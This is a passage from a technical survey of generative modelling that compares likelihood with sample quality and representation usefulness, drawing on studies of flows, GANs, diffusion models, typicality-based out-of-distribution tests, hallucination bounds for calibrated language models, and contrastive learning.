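With π = 1/2, this is the ordinary version. It behaves like the forward divergence when π is near 0 and like the reverse divergence when π is near 1. For the half-diamond sampler, JS_π/π grows without limit as π approaches 0, and JS_π/(1 − π) approaches 0.69 as π approaches 1. Huszár found that even the ordinary version behaves more like the reverse divergence when the model is too simple for the data, and he suggested that this may explain why adversarial networks produce good samples.

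That explanation is incomplete because it assumes an ideal discriminator. Raffel therefore calls it misleading to say that adversarial networks simply minimise a known divergence. Lucas and colleagues point to a more direct cause. The adversarial objective has two terms, and the one averaged over real data doesn't depend on the generator, so the generator learns only from the discriminator's output on generated samples.

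Huszár also showed how a method for improving samples can damage the density. Autoregressive models learn to predict each value from real preceding values, but during generation they use their own earlier output, including its mistakes. Scheduled sampling addresses this by sometimes replacing a real preceding value with a generated one during training. Huszár proved that for sequences of two values, if the first value is always replaced, the best model ignores it when predicting the second.

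On the diamond, such a model would draw x₁ and x₂ independently from their tent-shaped distributions, and one point in six would fall outside the diamond. Scheduled sampling had nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in an image-captioning competition, and Huszár speculated that this was because training had stopped before reaching this optimum.

### High density and typical samples

Huszár's surprise term treats the most probable images as the best-looking ones. But in high dimensions, the points of highest density can be very different from typical samples. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie between 53 and 58 units away, near √3072 ≈ 55.

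Samples practically never fall near the origin, even though the density there is e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample, because the region around the origin has so little volume. At distance r from the origin, the density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), and the surface area of the sphere with radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. Their product is proportional to the probability density of the distance, and it peaks at r = √3071. The typical set is the region where the log density is close to its average over samples, which in this example is a thin shell.

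This matters for anyone who wants to use a density model to detect unusual inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the coupling flow Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Its average code length was 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on the house numbers, so it gave the house numbers a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats per image higher. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. The effect did not occur when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

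For a restricted type of flow, the difference has been traced to the location and variance of the two data sets. The same effect appears with a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, whose samples lie about 55 units from the origin. New data with the same centre but half the variance lie about 39 units from the origin, and their average log density is 768 nats higher. These data are easy to tell apart from the model's samples, although every point has a higher density than a typical sample.

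In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) noted that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number. Similarly, a model of clothing pictures gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never produced. They proposed a test that compares a batch's average log density with the training data's average and rejects the batch if the difference is large in either direction.

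The test detected several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of data sets varied drastically between models. It also can't detect unfamiliar data whose log densities match those of the training data. Typicality therefore explains how data can have high density and still be absent from the samples, but testing for it isn't a dependable way to detect such data.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched diffusion models for images of very high density. They used the stochastic sampler from the previous section, but from a chosen noise level onward they stopped adding fresh noise and kept the full step along the score. For data that follow a standard normal distribution, this modified sampler takes a noisy point at x = 2 and time 3 to 0.5, the most probable clean value for that point, while the usual deterministic sampler takes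 it to 1.

On CIFAR-10, the images found in this way had higher likelihoods than all 512 ordinary samples in each comparison, but they were worse pictures. Depending on when the noise stopped, the high-density images from several models were blank, blurry or cartoonish, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always increased their likelihood, and stronger blurring increased it more.

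Karczewski and colleagues also found a 97% correlation between an image's likelihood and how little information it contained, measured by compressed file size. The test included seven levels of blur, from none to extreme, which probably contributed to the high correlation. We would expect a positive correlation from the link between likelihood and code length, because simple images need fewer bits. The result also counts against Huszár's first assumption, at least as a description of individual pictures, because a blurred face is less surprising than a sharp one in the technical sense but doesn't look better.

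### One network trained both ways

A flow has an exact density and produces samples quickly, so we can train the same network either by maximum likelihood or against a discriminator. Differences between the two trained versions then come from the objective, whereas differences between an adversarial network and a flow could also come from the architecture.

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained the model both ways on photographs of faces. For the adversarial version they used a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the generated probability to turn it into the data distribution. This distance can be small even when the two distributions don't overlap and the KL divergence is therefore infinite.

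Adversarial training produced more coherent faces, especially with a shallow network, which produced only locally coherent patches under maximum likelihood. But it gave worse densities. The deepest network needed 4.27 bits per dimension to encode new photographs when trained by maximum likelihood. After adversarial training, the code lengths exceeded the 8 bits per dimension of a model that treats all images as equally likely, and this was not due to a few outliers.

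The adversarial model scored −1.12 bits per dimension on its own samples, which corresponds to an effective spread of less than half a colour level per value. This means the generator had concentrated its output in a region with almost no volume. Real photographs lay outside that region. The samples looked like faces, but as a density the model was similar to a lookup table with very little blur.

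Grover and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and added a hybrid objective, the adversarial loss minus a multiple of the log-likelihood. Lucas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with variational autoencoders. The table shows both sets of results. Lower code lengths and higher inception scores are better, and the scores are comparable only within each network type.

| Network | Training | Bits per dimension | Inception score |
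|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP (Grover and colleagues) | Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Real NVP | Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Real NVP | Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |
| Autoencoder (Lucas and colleagues) | Likelihood | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Autoencoder | Adversarial | about 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Autoencoder | Both | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Autoencoder with invertible layers | Likelihood | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Autoencoder with invertible layers | Both | 3.9 | 7.1 |

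The objective has a large effect when the architecture stays the same, but the last row shows that a better architecture can improve both scores. Lucas and colleagues explain that an ordinary decoder treats the colour values as independent once the code is fixed. Maximum-likelihood training compensates by adding a lot of noise to each value, which a discriminator easily detects. Training against the discriminator pushes the noise towards zero, which greatly lowers the likelihood. Invertible layers after the decoder reduce this conflict by letting the model represent dependencies between pixels.

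The trade-off between likelihood and sample quality is common but not inevitable. On handwritten digits, Grover and colleagues' hybrid of maximum likelihood and adversarial training scored higher on both measures than either objective alone. Its log-likelihood was 3,343 nats, against 3,335 for maximum likelihood and 1,604 for adversarial training. Its MODE score, a measure of sample quality related to the inception score, was 9.37, against 7.42 and 9.24 respectively.

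Diffusion models have a similar trade-off because the training loss can weight some noise levels more than others. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) combines two pretrained models. A model trained for image quality removes most of the noise, then a model trained for likelihood handles the last steps. With a suitable switching point, the combination did well on both FID and likelihood.

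Grover and colleagues also tried a blurred lookup table, which puts the same bell curve around every training image. For some amounts of blur, it beat the adversarially trained flow in both likelihood and inception score. This shows that the adversarial flow's density was very poor and that the inception score doesn't penalise copying, but it is little evidence that lookup tables are good models.

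Danihelka and colleagues used a test that can detect copying. They trained a new discriminator on held-out photographs and the generator's samples, then used it to estimate the generator's distance from the training set and from a separate test set. The distance to the training set was smaller, which showed that the generator had overfit under both kinds of training.

### Using a discriminator to raise the likelihood

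The strongest connection between the two goals comes from a theorem. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, showed that any method of telling a model's samples from real data can also improve its likelihood. Let f(x) be a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for generated points. Its advantage a is the average of f over the model's samples minus the average over the training data. If a is positive, we can reduce the probability of suspicious points:

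q′(x) = q(x) e^(−a f(x))/Z.

Here Z is the new normalising constant. The average log-likelihood of the training data rises by at least a²/2 nats.

The proof starts from the change in the average log-likelihood, which is −a times the average of f over the data, minus log Z. Since e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2 for positive y, and f is at most 1, log Z is at most −a times the average of f over the model's samples, plus a²/2. Substituting this bound gives a gain of at least a² − a²/2 = a²/2.

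For the mixture with 99% static, a perfect detector of static has an advantage of 0.99, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.49 nats. The actual gain from one step is 0.97 nats, and the share of static falls to 97.4%. Repeating the procedure removes more static. Bad samples are therefore always evidence that a better density exists, provided the model can represent the correction.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling the ages of the world's population with a uniform distribution from 0 to m. Maximum likelihood sets m to the age of the oldest person, which was 119 when they wrote. About 17% of the sampled ages are then at least 100, which makes the samples easy to distinguish from real data. A smaller m would give more realistic samples but an infinite loss. The conflict disappears if the family of distributions is rich enough to correct the excess of very old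 people, and they attribute the apparent difference between density estimation and sampling largely to families that are too weak.

The gain that the theorem guarantees is at most half a nat per step, because no advantage can exceed 1, while differences between image models run to thousands of nats. A model with limited capacity can therefore gain much more likelihood by predicting fine texture slightly better than by removing an obvious flaw from its samples, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

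A second theorem covers the opposite direction. If a model q′ has a better likelihood than q, and their densities never differ by more than a factor of C, then some function tells q's samples from the training data with an advantage of at least

(gain in log-likelihood)/(2 log C).

For images, log C can be enormous. If it is 10,000, a gain of 1,800 nats guarantees an advantage of only 0.09.

Computing Z is also impractical for images. For text, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this by correcting one token at a time, so each Z is a sum over the vocabulary. They think this partly explains why adversarial training has been much less useful for language than for images. Language models can already compute and maximise their likelihood directly.

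### Generators and evaluators

Even if a generator and a density describe the same distribution, it may be infeasible to get one from the other. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes learning a generator, which turns random bits into samples, from learning an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given point. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that each can be converted into the other if the data are discrete and computing time is unlimited. One can run the generator on every possible string of random bits and count the outputs, or use the evaluator to list every possible point with its probability and draw from the list.

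When computing time is limited, being able to sample from a distribution doesn't guarantee being able to compute its probabilities. Kearns and colleagues considered circuits in which each output bit is 1 if at least one of a few random input bits is 1. For instance, let a, b and c be fair coin flips, with outputs "a or b" and "b or c". Sampling takes three flips. To find the probability that both outputs are 1, we have to count the combinations of flips that make them both 1, and five of the eight do. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, sampling is still easy, but under standard assumptions about computation no efficient method can evaluate the probabilities.

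Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions for which the opposite holds. As a rough illustration, suppose the data are random messages, each paired with its only valid signature from a particular sender. Anyone can check a signature with the sender's public key, so the probability of any pair is easy to compute. It is zero if the signature is invalid and the same positive number otherwise. But a learner without the secret key can't feasibly forge signatures for new messages, so it can only repeat the pairs it has seen.

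These results concern specially constructed distributions and don't prove that photographs or text have either property. They do rule out a general method that efficiently converts every good generator into a good density or the reverse. An adversarial network is a generator without a practical evaluator, and an energy-based model is closer to an evaluator without a practical generator.

### Probable text and true statements

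A language model evaluates and generates text with the same network, but the two uses can have different requirements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about what a particular person had for lunch and where. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word should give some probability to "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model makes up the whole sentence from scratch, the sentence is almost certainly false.

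An example with birthdays shows why this behaviour has a higher likelihood. Suppose every text in the training distribution states someone's correct birthday, and a model has to complete the sentence for a person it has never seen. Its best prediction gives each of the 365 days the same probability, for a loss of log 365, or 5.9 nats. A sample from this prediction is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it gives the real text probability zero, so its loss is infinite.

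Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound on how often calibrated models generate false statements. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text. The bound uses Alan Turing and I. J. Good's result that the next fact is new with probability close to the share of observations whose fact has appeared exactly once. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly this much probability to statements that were not in its training data. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

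For n training documents with at most one fact each, all of them correct, their bound is

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible false ones. The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets, if all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. With a million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once and a negligible F/H, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19.3% of the time.

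Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and other kinds of error. They use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold, and show that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V/E − δ.

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If the training data contain no pattern that separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does badly and the generated text must contain errors. A model that exactly matched an error-free data distribution would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that learning that distribution would take too much data to be practical. A lookup table of true texts would also make no errors, but it fails as a density estimator.

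The bounds do not apply to every kind of mistake. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for calibrated models to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to books that appear many times in the training data. The bounds also do not make false statements unavoidable in a finished product, because developers can give up some calibration. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. Training after the initial text prediction reduced false statements but made the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test less accurate.

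## Representation and why likelihood does not determine it

A good representation makes later tasks easier, for example by letting a linear classifier succeed with few labelled examples. The usual test, called a linear probe, measures the accuracy of such a classifier on features from a frozen network. The test doesn't use the probability that the model assigns to a data point. A model can have the highest possible likelihood while its latent variables are useless for every later task.

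### The best code depends on the task

In the diamond example, x₁ + x₂ = √2 s₁ and x₁ − x₂ = √2 s₂. Suppose we can keep only one number for each point. If the task is to predict the sign of s₁, we will always be right if we keep x₁ + x₂, but only half the time if we keep x₁ − x₂. For the sign of s₂, these results are reversed. Keeping x₁ is a compromise that lets us predict each sign correctly three times out of four.

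Keeping all the information doesn't guarantee a good representation either. Suppose the task is to tell whether the two sources have the same sign. The pair (x₁, x₂) determines the answer, but a linear classifier on this pair gets at most two thirds of the points right. The feature x₁² − x₂² equals 2s₁s₂, which is positive exactly when the signs agree. A linear classifier on this feature is always right, even though we can't recover the point from the feature.

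Tomczak's *Is the Likelihood-based Deep Generative Modeling appropriate for Representation Learning?* (2021) quotes two definitions from a 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. The first is that a good representation is useful as input to a supervised predictor, and the second is that it often captures the posterior distribution of the factors that explain the observation. The definitions agree when the supervised task depends on those factors in a simple way. For the same-sign task, the pair (s₁, s₂) meets the second definition perfectly but is no better for a linear classifier than (x₁, x₂).

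### A perfect density with an empty code

In *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, Huszár points out that maximum likelihood trains a latent-variable model's p_θ(x), which averages over z, but the usefulness of the representation depends on the posterior p_θ(z|x). Three models of the diamond show how little p_θ(x) constrains p_θ(z|x).

- The latent variable is (s₁, s₂), and the decoder applies the mixing formulas. The code contains both sources.
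- The latent variable is s₁ alone, and the decoder draws s₂ at random before mixing. The code is perfect for the sign of s₁ and useless for that of s₂.
- The latent variable is any random number, and the decoder ignores it. It draws x₁ from the tent-shaped distribution and then x₂ from its interval, like the autoregressive model.

All three produce exactly the density of the diamond, so no amount of extra data can separate them by likelihood.

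The third model works for any data distribution. If p_θ(x|z) = p(x) for every z, then

p_θ(x) = ∫ p(x) p(z) dz = p(x),

because p(z) integrates to one. By Bayes' rule,

p_θ(z|x) = p_θ(x|z) p(z)/p_θ(x) = p(z).

The posterior is the same for every data point, so the code contains no information about x. This can happen whenever the decoder can represent p(x) without using z, and an autoregressive decoder with enough capacity can do that.

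Ignored codes are common in practice. Variational autoencoders for text usually ended up ignoring z when they had an autoregressive decoder. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) argued that this would happen even with a perfect optimiser, though many had blamed the optimiser. If the decoder ignores z, the posterior equals the prior, which the encoder can match exactly, so the evidence lower bound equals the log-likelihood. Using z usually makes the posterior too complicated for the encoder to match, which leaves the bound below the log-likelihood.

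Their remedy is to weaken the decoder. A decoder that sees only a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture but not the overall shape of an object, so shape has to be encoded in z. This gives the designer control over the code but requires deciding in advance which information is worth keeping. Tomczak likewise concludes that the likelihood gives no incentive to learn useful representations, and suggests paying more attention to how the model is built.

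### Rate and distortion

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) splits the evidence lower bound into two quantities. The rate R is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The distortion D is the average of −log p_θ(x|z) for codes drawn from the encoder, so it is low when the decoder reconstructs well. The average bound is −(R + D).

The two quantities also limit the mutual information I between x and z, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

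H − D ≤ I ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data. With sufficiently flexible networks, the best possible sum R + D is H, and any split of that sum is possible. At one end, R = 0 and the decoder does all the work. At the other, D = 0 and the code stores the entire data point. The bound is the same at both ends and everywhere between them.

Alemi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one hidden yes-or-no variable, which shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. A very flexible model trained by maximising the bound matched the data distribution, but its rate was 0.0002 nats and its codes mixed the two groups. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats. It matched the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and separated the codes into two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the points, as in the true process.

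In experiments on handwritten digits, they multiplied the rate in the training objective by a weight β, which is 1 in an ordinary variational autoencoder. The results below come from a single architecture with a strong decoder.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Lower bound (nats) | Content of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Digit and stroke width |
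| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Digit and detailed style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |

The first two models' bounds differ by only 0.3 nats, although one model's code is empty and the other's identifies the digit. The best bound in all 209 training runs, −80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero. With β = 1, nearly all of the 12 architectures either ignored the code or used it to store style as well as the digit.

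Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting the rate separately, which shows whether a code is empty. But the rate measures how much information a code contains, not how useful that information is. The codes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ contain equal amounts of information about a point in the diamond, yet each is useless for the other's task. Setting the right rate was enough in the artificial example because the data had only one hidden variable and the experimenters knew how much information it carried.

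### How accurate the posterior has to be

Arora and Risteski gave a different reason why density estimation may fail to produce useful features. They supposed that nature draws a hidden h and an observation x together, and that the label of x is some function of h. To classify x, we draw a value from an approximate posterior q(h|x) and apply that function. They claimed that if

KL(q(h|x)‖p(h|x)) ≤ 2ε²,

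then using q instead of the true posterior changes the classification result with probability less than ε.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε, so the probability of any event, including an error, changes by at most ε. Two separate draws can disagree with probability greater than ε, even if both come from the true posterior.

For an ε of 1%, Arora and Risteski's condition requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. This is sufficient for the posterior to work, but the condition doesn't show that less accurate posteriors fail. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the posterior has to be extremely accurate, which would explain why density models rarely give good features.

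The simple variational autoencoder from the section on likelihood is a counterexample. For x = 2, the true posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2, while the encoder's distribution has the same mean but variance 1. The divergence is 0.15 nats, so under the guarantee the error rate could change by up to 28 percentage points. If the task is to tell whether z is positive, the probability that it is positive is 92% under the true posterior and 84% under the encoder, a difference of 8 points. If we classify by the mean instead of a random draw, there is no difference, because both means are 1.

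The divergence can even be infinite without making the representation less useful. Suppose an encoder for the diamond returns s₁ correctly but gives −s₂ instead of s₂. Its output almost never matches the true sources, so its divergence from the true posterior is infinite. A linear probe trained on this output still gets both signs right, because it learns to reverse the second one. In Arora and Risteski's argument, the classifier applied to h is fixed, whereas a linear probe is trained on the encoder's output. The case against likelihood therefore rests on the ignored code, which is an actual failure, rather than on the size of this bound.

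### Learning features by prediction

Even when a model uses its code, the likelihood depends mostly on detail. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) note that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label with 1,024 possible values contains 10. At TarFlow's 2.99 bits per dimension, a 64 by 64 pixel photograph takes about 36,700 bits. The label's 10 bits are less than 0.03% of that and change the score by less than 0.001 bits per dimension, too little to show up in published results.

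Self-supervised methods replace the likelihood with an artificial prediction task whose answers come from the data. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar features to two views of the same image, such as two random crops, and dissimilar features to different images. Masked prediction hides part of a data point and predicts it from the rest. Masked autoencoders do this with image patches, and masked language models do it with words.

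Other methods predict the features of the hidden part instead of its pixels, so the network doesn't have to reproduce details such as individual blades of grass. But an encoder can make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same features. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that contrastive methods prevent this collapse by making the features of unrelated data points less similar. Methods without such comparisons need another way to keep the features varied.

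The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. Let c be a context, such as the features of the first part of a recording. The network receives N candidates for what comes next. One candidate, x⁺, is the true continuation, and the others are random samples. The network gives each candidate x_j a positive score f(x_j, c), and

InfoNCE loss = −average of log [f(x⁺, c)/Σ_j f(x_j, c)].

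If the true continuation scores 6 and three others score 2, 1 and 1, the network gives the true continuation a probability of 6/10, for a loss of 0.51.

To find the best score, we need the probability that candidate i is the true one. It is proportional to p(x_i|c) times the product of p(x_l) over all the other candidates. Dividing by the product of p(x_l) over all candidates, which is the same for every i, leaves

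f(x, c) proportional to p(x|c)/p(x).

As in noise-contrastive estimation, a classifier learns a ratio of densities. Here both densities are unknown, so the ratio doesn't provide a density for x. The ratio also removes irrelevant detail. Suppose x consists of a part a that depends on the context c and a part b that is independent of both a and c. Then p(b) cancels from the ratio p(x|c)/p(x), leaving p(a|c)/p(a). A likelihood model would have to learn p(b) as well.

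Van den Oord and colleagues tested the method on speech, with one feature vector for every 10 milliseconds. When the network predicted 12 steps ahead, a linear probe identified the speech sound correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for standard hand-designed features and 74.6% for a network trained on labels. When it predicted only two steps ahead, accuracy was 28.5%, about the same as for an untrained network. Neighbouring moments of a recording are similar in many superficial ways, so only the longer prediction requires the network to represent the sound being spoken. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear classifier raised accuracy from 64.6% to 72.5%, so the features contained some information that the linear probe could not extract.

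### When prediction provably helps

In *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020), Lee, Lei and colleagues proved that an artificial prediction task can produce exactly the right features. They split each data point into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assumed that the parts are independent given the label Y. Huszár gives the example of a face, where the eyes and the mouth might be independent given the person's age, gender and ethnicity.

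The network predicts X₂ from X₁ with squared error, so the best prediction is the average of X₂ given X₁. We can calculate this average separately for each label and weight the results by the probability of the label. Because of the independence assumption, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the label is known. Therefore

average of X₂ given X₁ = Σ_y P(Y = y|X₁) × (average of X₂ given Y = y).

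The averages on the right are fixed vectors, one for each label. If they are linearly independent, we can solve for the label probabilities with a linear formula. For example, suppose X₂ has two coordinates and averages (4, 0) for dogs and (0, 2) for cats. If the network predicts (3, 0.5), the probabilities must be 3/4 for a dog and 1/4 for a cat. So a linear classifier on the prediction is enough, however complicated the relationship between X₁ and the label. The number of labelled examples needed grows roughly with the number of classes.

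The diamond does not meet these conditions. For any x₁, the possible values of x₂ are symmetric around zero, so the best prediction of x₂ is always 0. The network learns a constant, which is useless for every task.

Lee and colleagues call exact independence a strong assumption that "is rarely satisfied in practice". Their main theorem allows approximate independence and additional latent variables, with an error that grows with the remaining dependence. The proof explains why masked and contrastive tasks can work, but also shows that success depends on choosing parts that share the label and little else. Huszár adds in his slides that the training loss usually has several minima, some of them bad, and describes successful transfer as something of a miracle.

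### The mutual-information explanation

Minimizing the InfoNCE loss can also be interpreted as maximizing a lower bound on mutual information, because the mutual information between x and c is at least log N minus the loss. Many researchers took this to be the reason contrastive learning works. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested that explanation on handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They gave one encoder the top half of each image and another the bottom half, then used a linear probe to identify the digit from the features of the top half. A linear probe on the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85% of the time.

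In the first experiment, both encoders were invertible flows. An invertible function loses no information, so the mutual information between the two sets of features was constant throughout training. Training with InfoNCE still raised the probe's accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification difficult, and its features were worse than raw pixels. Mutual information was at its maximum in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

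A tighter estimate of mutual information didn't produce better features either. When a more flexible network compared the two sets of features, the bound on mutual information became tighter, but the features were barely better than raw pixels. A simple bilinear comparison gave the loosest bound and the best features. In another test, two types of encoder reached the same value of the bound, but the convolutional one had clearly better features, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained on labels.

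Tschannen and colleagues proposed that InfoNCE works because it places the features of matching views close together and those of other examples further away, which suits a linear classifier. This also explains why a simple function for comparing features works well, since the encoder then has to produce that arrangement itself. The experiments used small images and networks, but the argument about invertible encoders applies at any scale.

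Contrastive learning is still connected to likelihood. *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) shows that, with unlimited samples, InfoNCE equals the evidence lower bound of a latent-variable model, up to a constant. The model is defined through its encoder and doesn't need a separate decoder to generate pixels. A likelihood objective can therefore reward useful features if the model is designed for it. This is consistent with the three models of the diamond, which show only that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee a useful code.

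### What happens to detail

A classifier benefits when the features leave out irrelevant detail, because with few labels it can easily fit chance correlations between that detail and the class. Reconstruction, however, requires the detail to be kept. Suppose images in a collection vary in brightness with variance 100 and in ear shape with variance 1, both in the same pixel units. If the code can hold only one number, encoding brightness leaves a squared error of 1, while encoding ear shape leaves an error of 100. Training by reconstruction therefore keeps brightness, even if the later task is to tell cats from dogs.

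Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this effect on small photographs from 200 classes. When they kept only the directions in pixel space with the most variation, which accounted for 90% of the variance, a network trained on the filtered images reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the directions with the least variation, which accounted for 20%, accuracy rose to 55%. Autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first. In another experiment, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error gave accuracies from 50% to almost 90% on ten ImageNet classes.

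The conflict depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, the features that helped reconstruction also helped classification. Balestriero and LeCun proved that hiding parts of the image can improve the features, while adding Gaussian noise doesn't. Their theory is mainly about linear models and the early phase of training, so it doesn't establish what a large diffusion model learns from Gaussian noise at many levels.

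To generate data, a model has to produce the detail, but its code doesn't have to contain it. In the second model of the diamond, the code is s₁ and the decoder draws s₂ at random, so the samples fill the diamond perfectly. If the decoder instead output the average point for each code, every sample would fall on the line x₁ = x₂. Leaving detail out of the code therefore harms generation only if nothing later in the model can supply it.

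Diffusion models have to produce fine detail with the same network that represents content. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the layers of the 28-layer model SiT-XL/2. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly. They suggest that the later layers lose some information about content to produce fine detail.

The size of this fall depends on the architecture. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) studied diffusion networks that already separate an encoder from a decoder. Accuracy fell from the best encoder layer to the encoder's output by 7.8 percentage points in the large version and 4.7 in the extra-large one. A modified design reduced these falls to 1.2 and 1.1 points.

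### Do generators learn good features?

The table compares linear probes on ImageNet for several image encoders. The first four results come from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *LeJEPA* (2025) reports its own result, and the DINOv3 figure comes from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

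| Encoder | Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | Reconstructing images from a short code | 8.0% |
| MAE-B | Predicting hidden patches | 68.0% |
| SigLIP2-B | Matching images with text | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-B | Matching features of different views | 84.5% |
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | Predicting features | 77.1% |
| DINOv3-L | Matching features of different views | 87.0% |

Many diffusion models learn to generate the codes of an autoencoder called SD-VAE. These codes reconstruct images well but are almost useless to a linear probe. The encoders in the table differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training task. LeJEPA's model learned only from ImageNet, while the DINO models learned from far larger collections. A linear probe also understates how useful masked autoencoders can be, because they do much better when the whole network is trained further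 on labels. Balestriero and LeCun cite an increase from 70% to 84%.

DINOv3's features are meant for more than classification. *DINOv3* (2025) tests the frozen features of individual patches on tasks such as outlining objects, estimating depth and tracking. A network could correctly name the main object in a picture and still do badly on these tasks, which is another reason not to treat one probe as a measure of overall representation quality.

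The generator learns better features than SD-VAE. Yu and colleagues found that SiT-XL/2 had reasonably high probe accuracy at its best layer, and that its features became more similar to DINOv2's as the model grew and trained for longer. But even after 7 million training steps, its accuracy was well below DINOv2's. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Gabeur and colleagues that adapted pretrained image generators to general-purpose visual perception. Generators therefore contain useful information about images, though they may need further training to make it easy to use.

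### Generators that borrow features

Good features can also help a generator. Yu and colleagues developed representation alignment (REPA), which adds a second term to the diffusion loss. The generator receives a noisy image, and a small extra network uses the output of one of the generator's early layers to predict DINOv2's features of the clean image. The added term rewards similarity between the predicted and actual features of each patch.

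With this term, SiT-XL/2 needed fewer than 400,000 steps to match the image quality that the original model reached after 7 million. Its final FID with guidance improved from 2.06 to 1.80, and to 1.42 when guidance was applied only at certain noise levels. Aligning only the first few blocks was enough, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this lets the later blocks model detail.

Zheng and colleagues went further and replaced SD-VAE with a representation autoencoder, which pairs a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 with a decoder trained to turn its features back into pixels. The diffusion model then generates these features. With DINOv2, the FID between reconstructed and original photographs was 0.49, better than the 0.62 for SD-VAE, although many researchers had assumed that features trained for meaning would lose too much detail to be used this way.

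This is less of a contradiction than it seems. DINOv2-B produces 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 196,608, which is the same as the number of colour values in a 256 by 256 pixel image. SD-VAE reduces the same image to 4,096 numbers. The patch features therefore have plenty of room for detail as well as information about content. Also, FID compares collections of images, so a low value doesn't mean that each reconstruction matches its original exactly.

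At first, the new codes made generation worse. A standard diffusion transformer had an FID of 23.1 with DINOv2 features and 7.1 with SD-VAE codes. Zheng and colleagues found that the network's layers must be at least as wide as a patch's feature vector, because the added noise fills all 768 dimensions. They proved that even on a data set with one image, a network of width 384 can't remove more than half of the error, so its loss can't fall below 0.5. The measured loss was 0.52. With a wider design and other changes, the FID fell to 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it.

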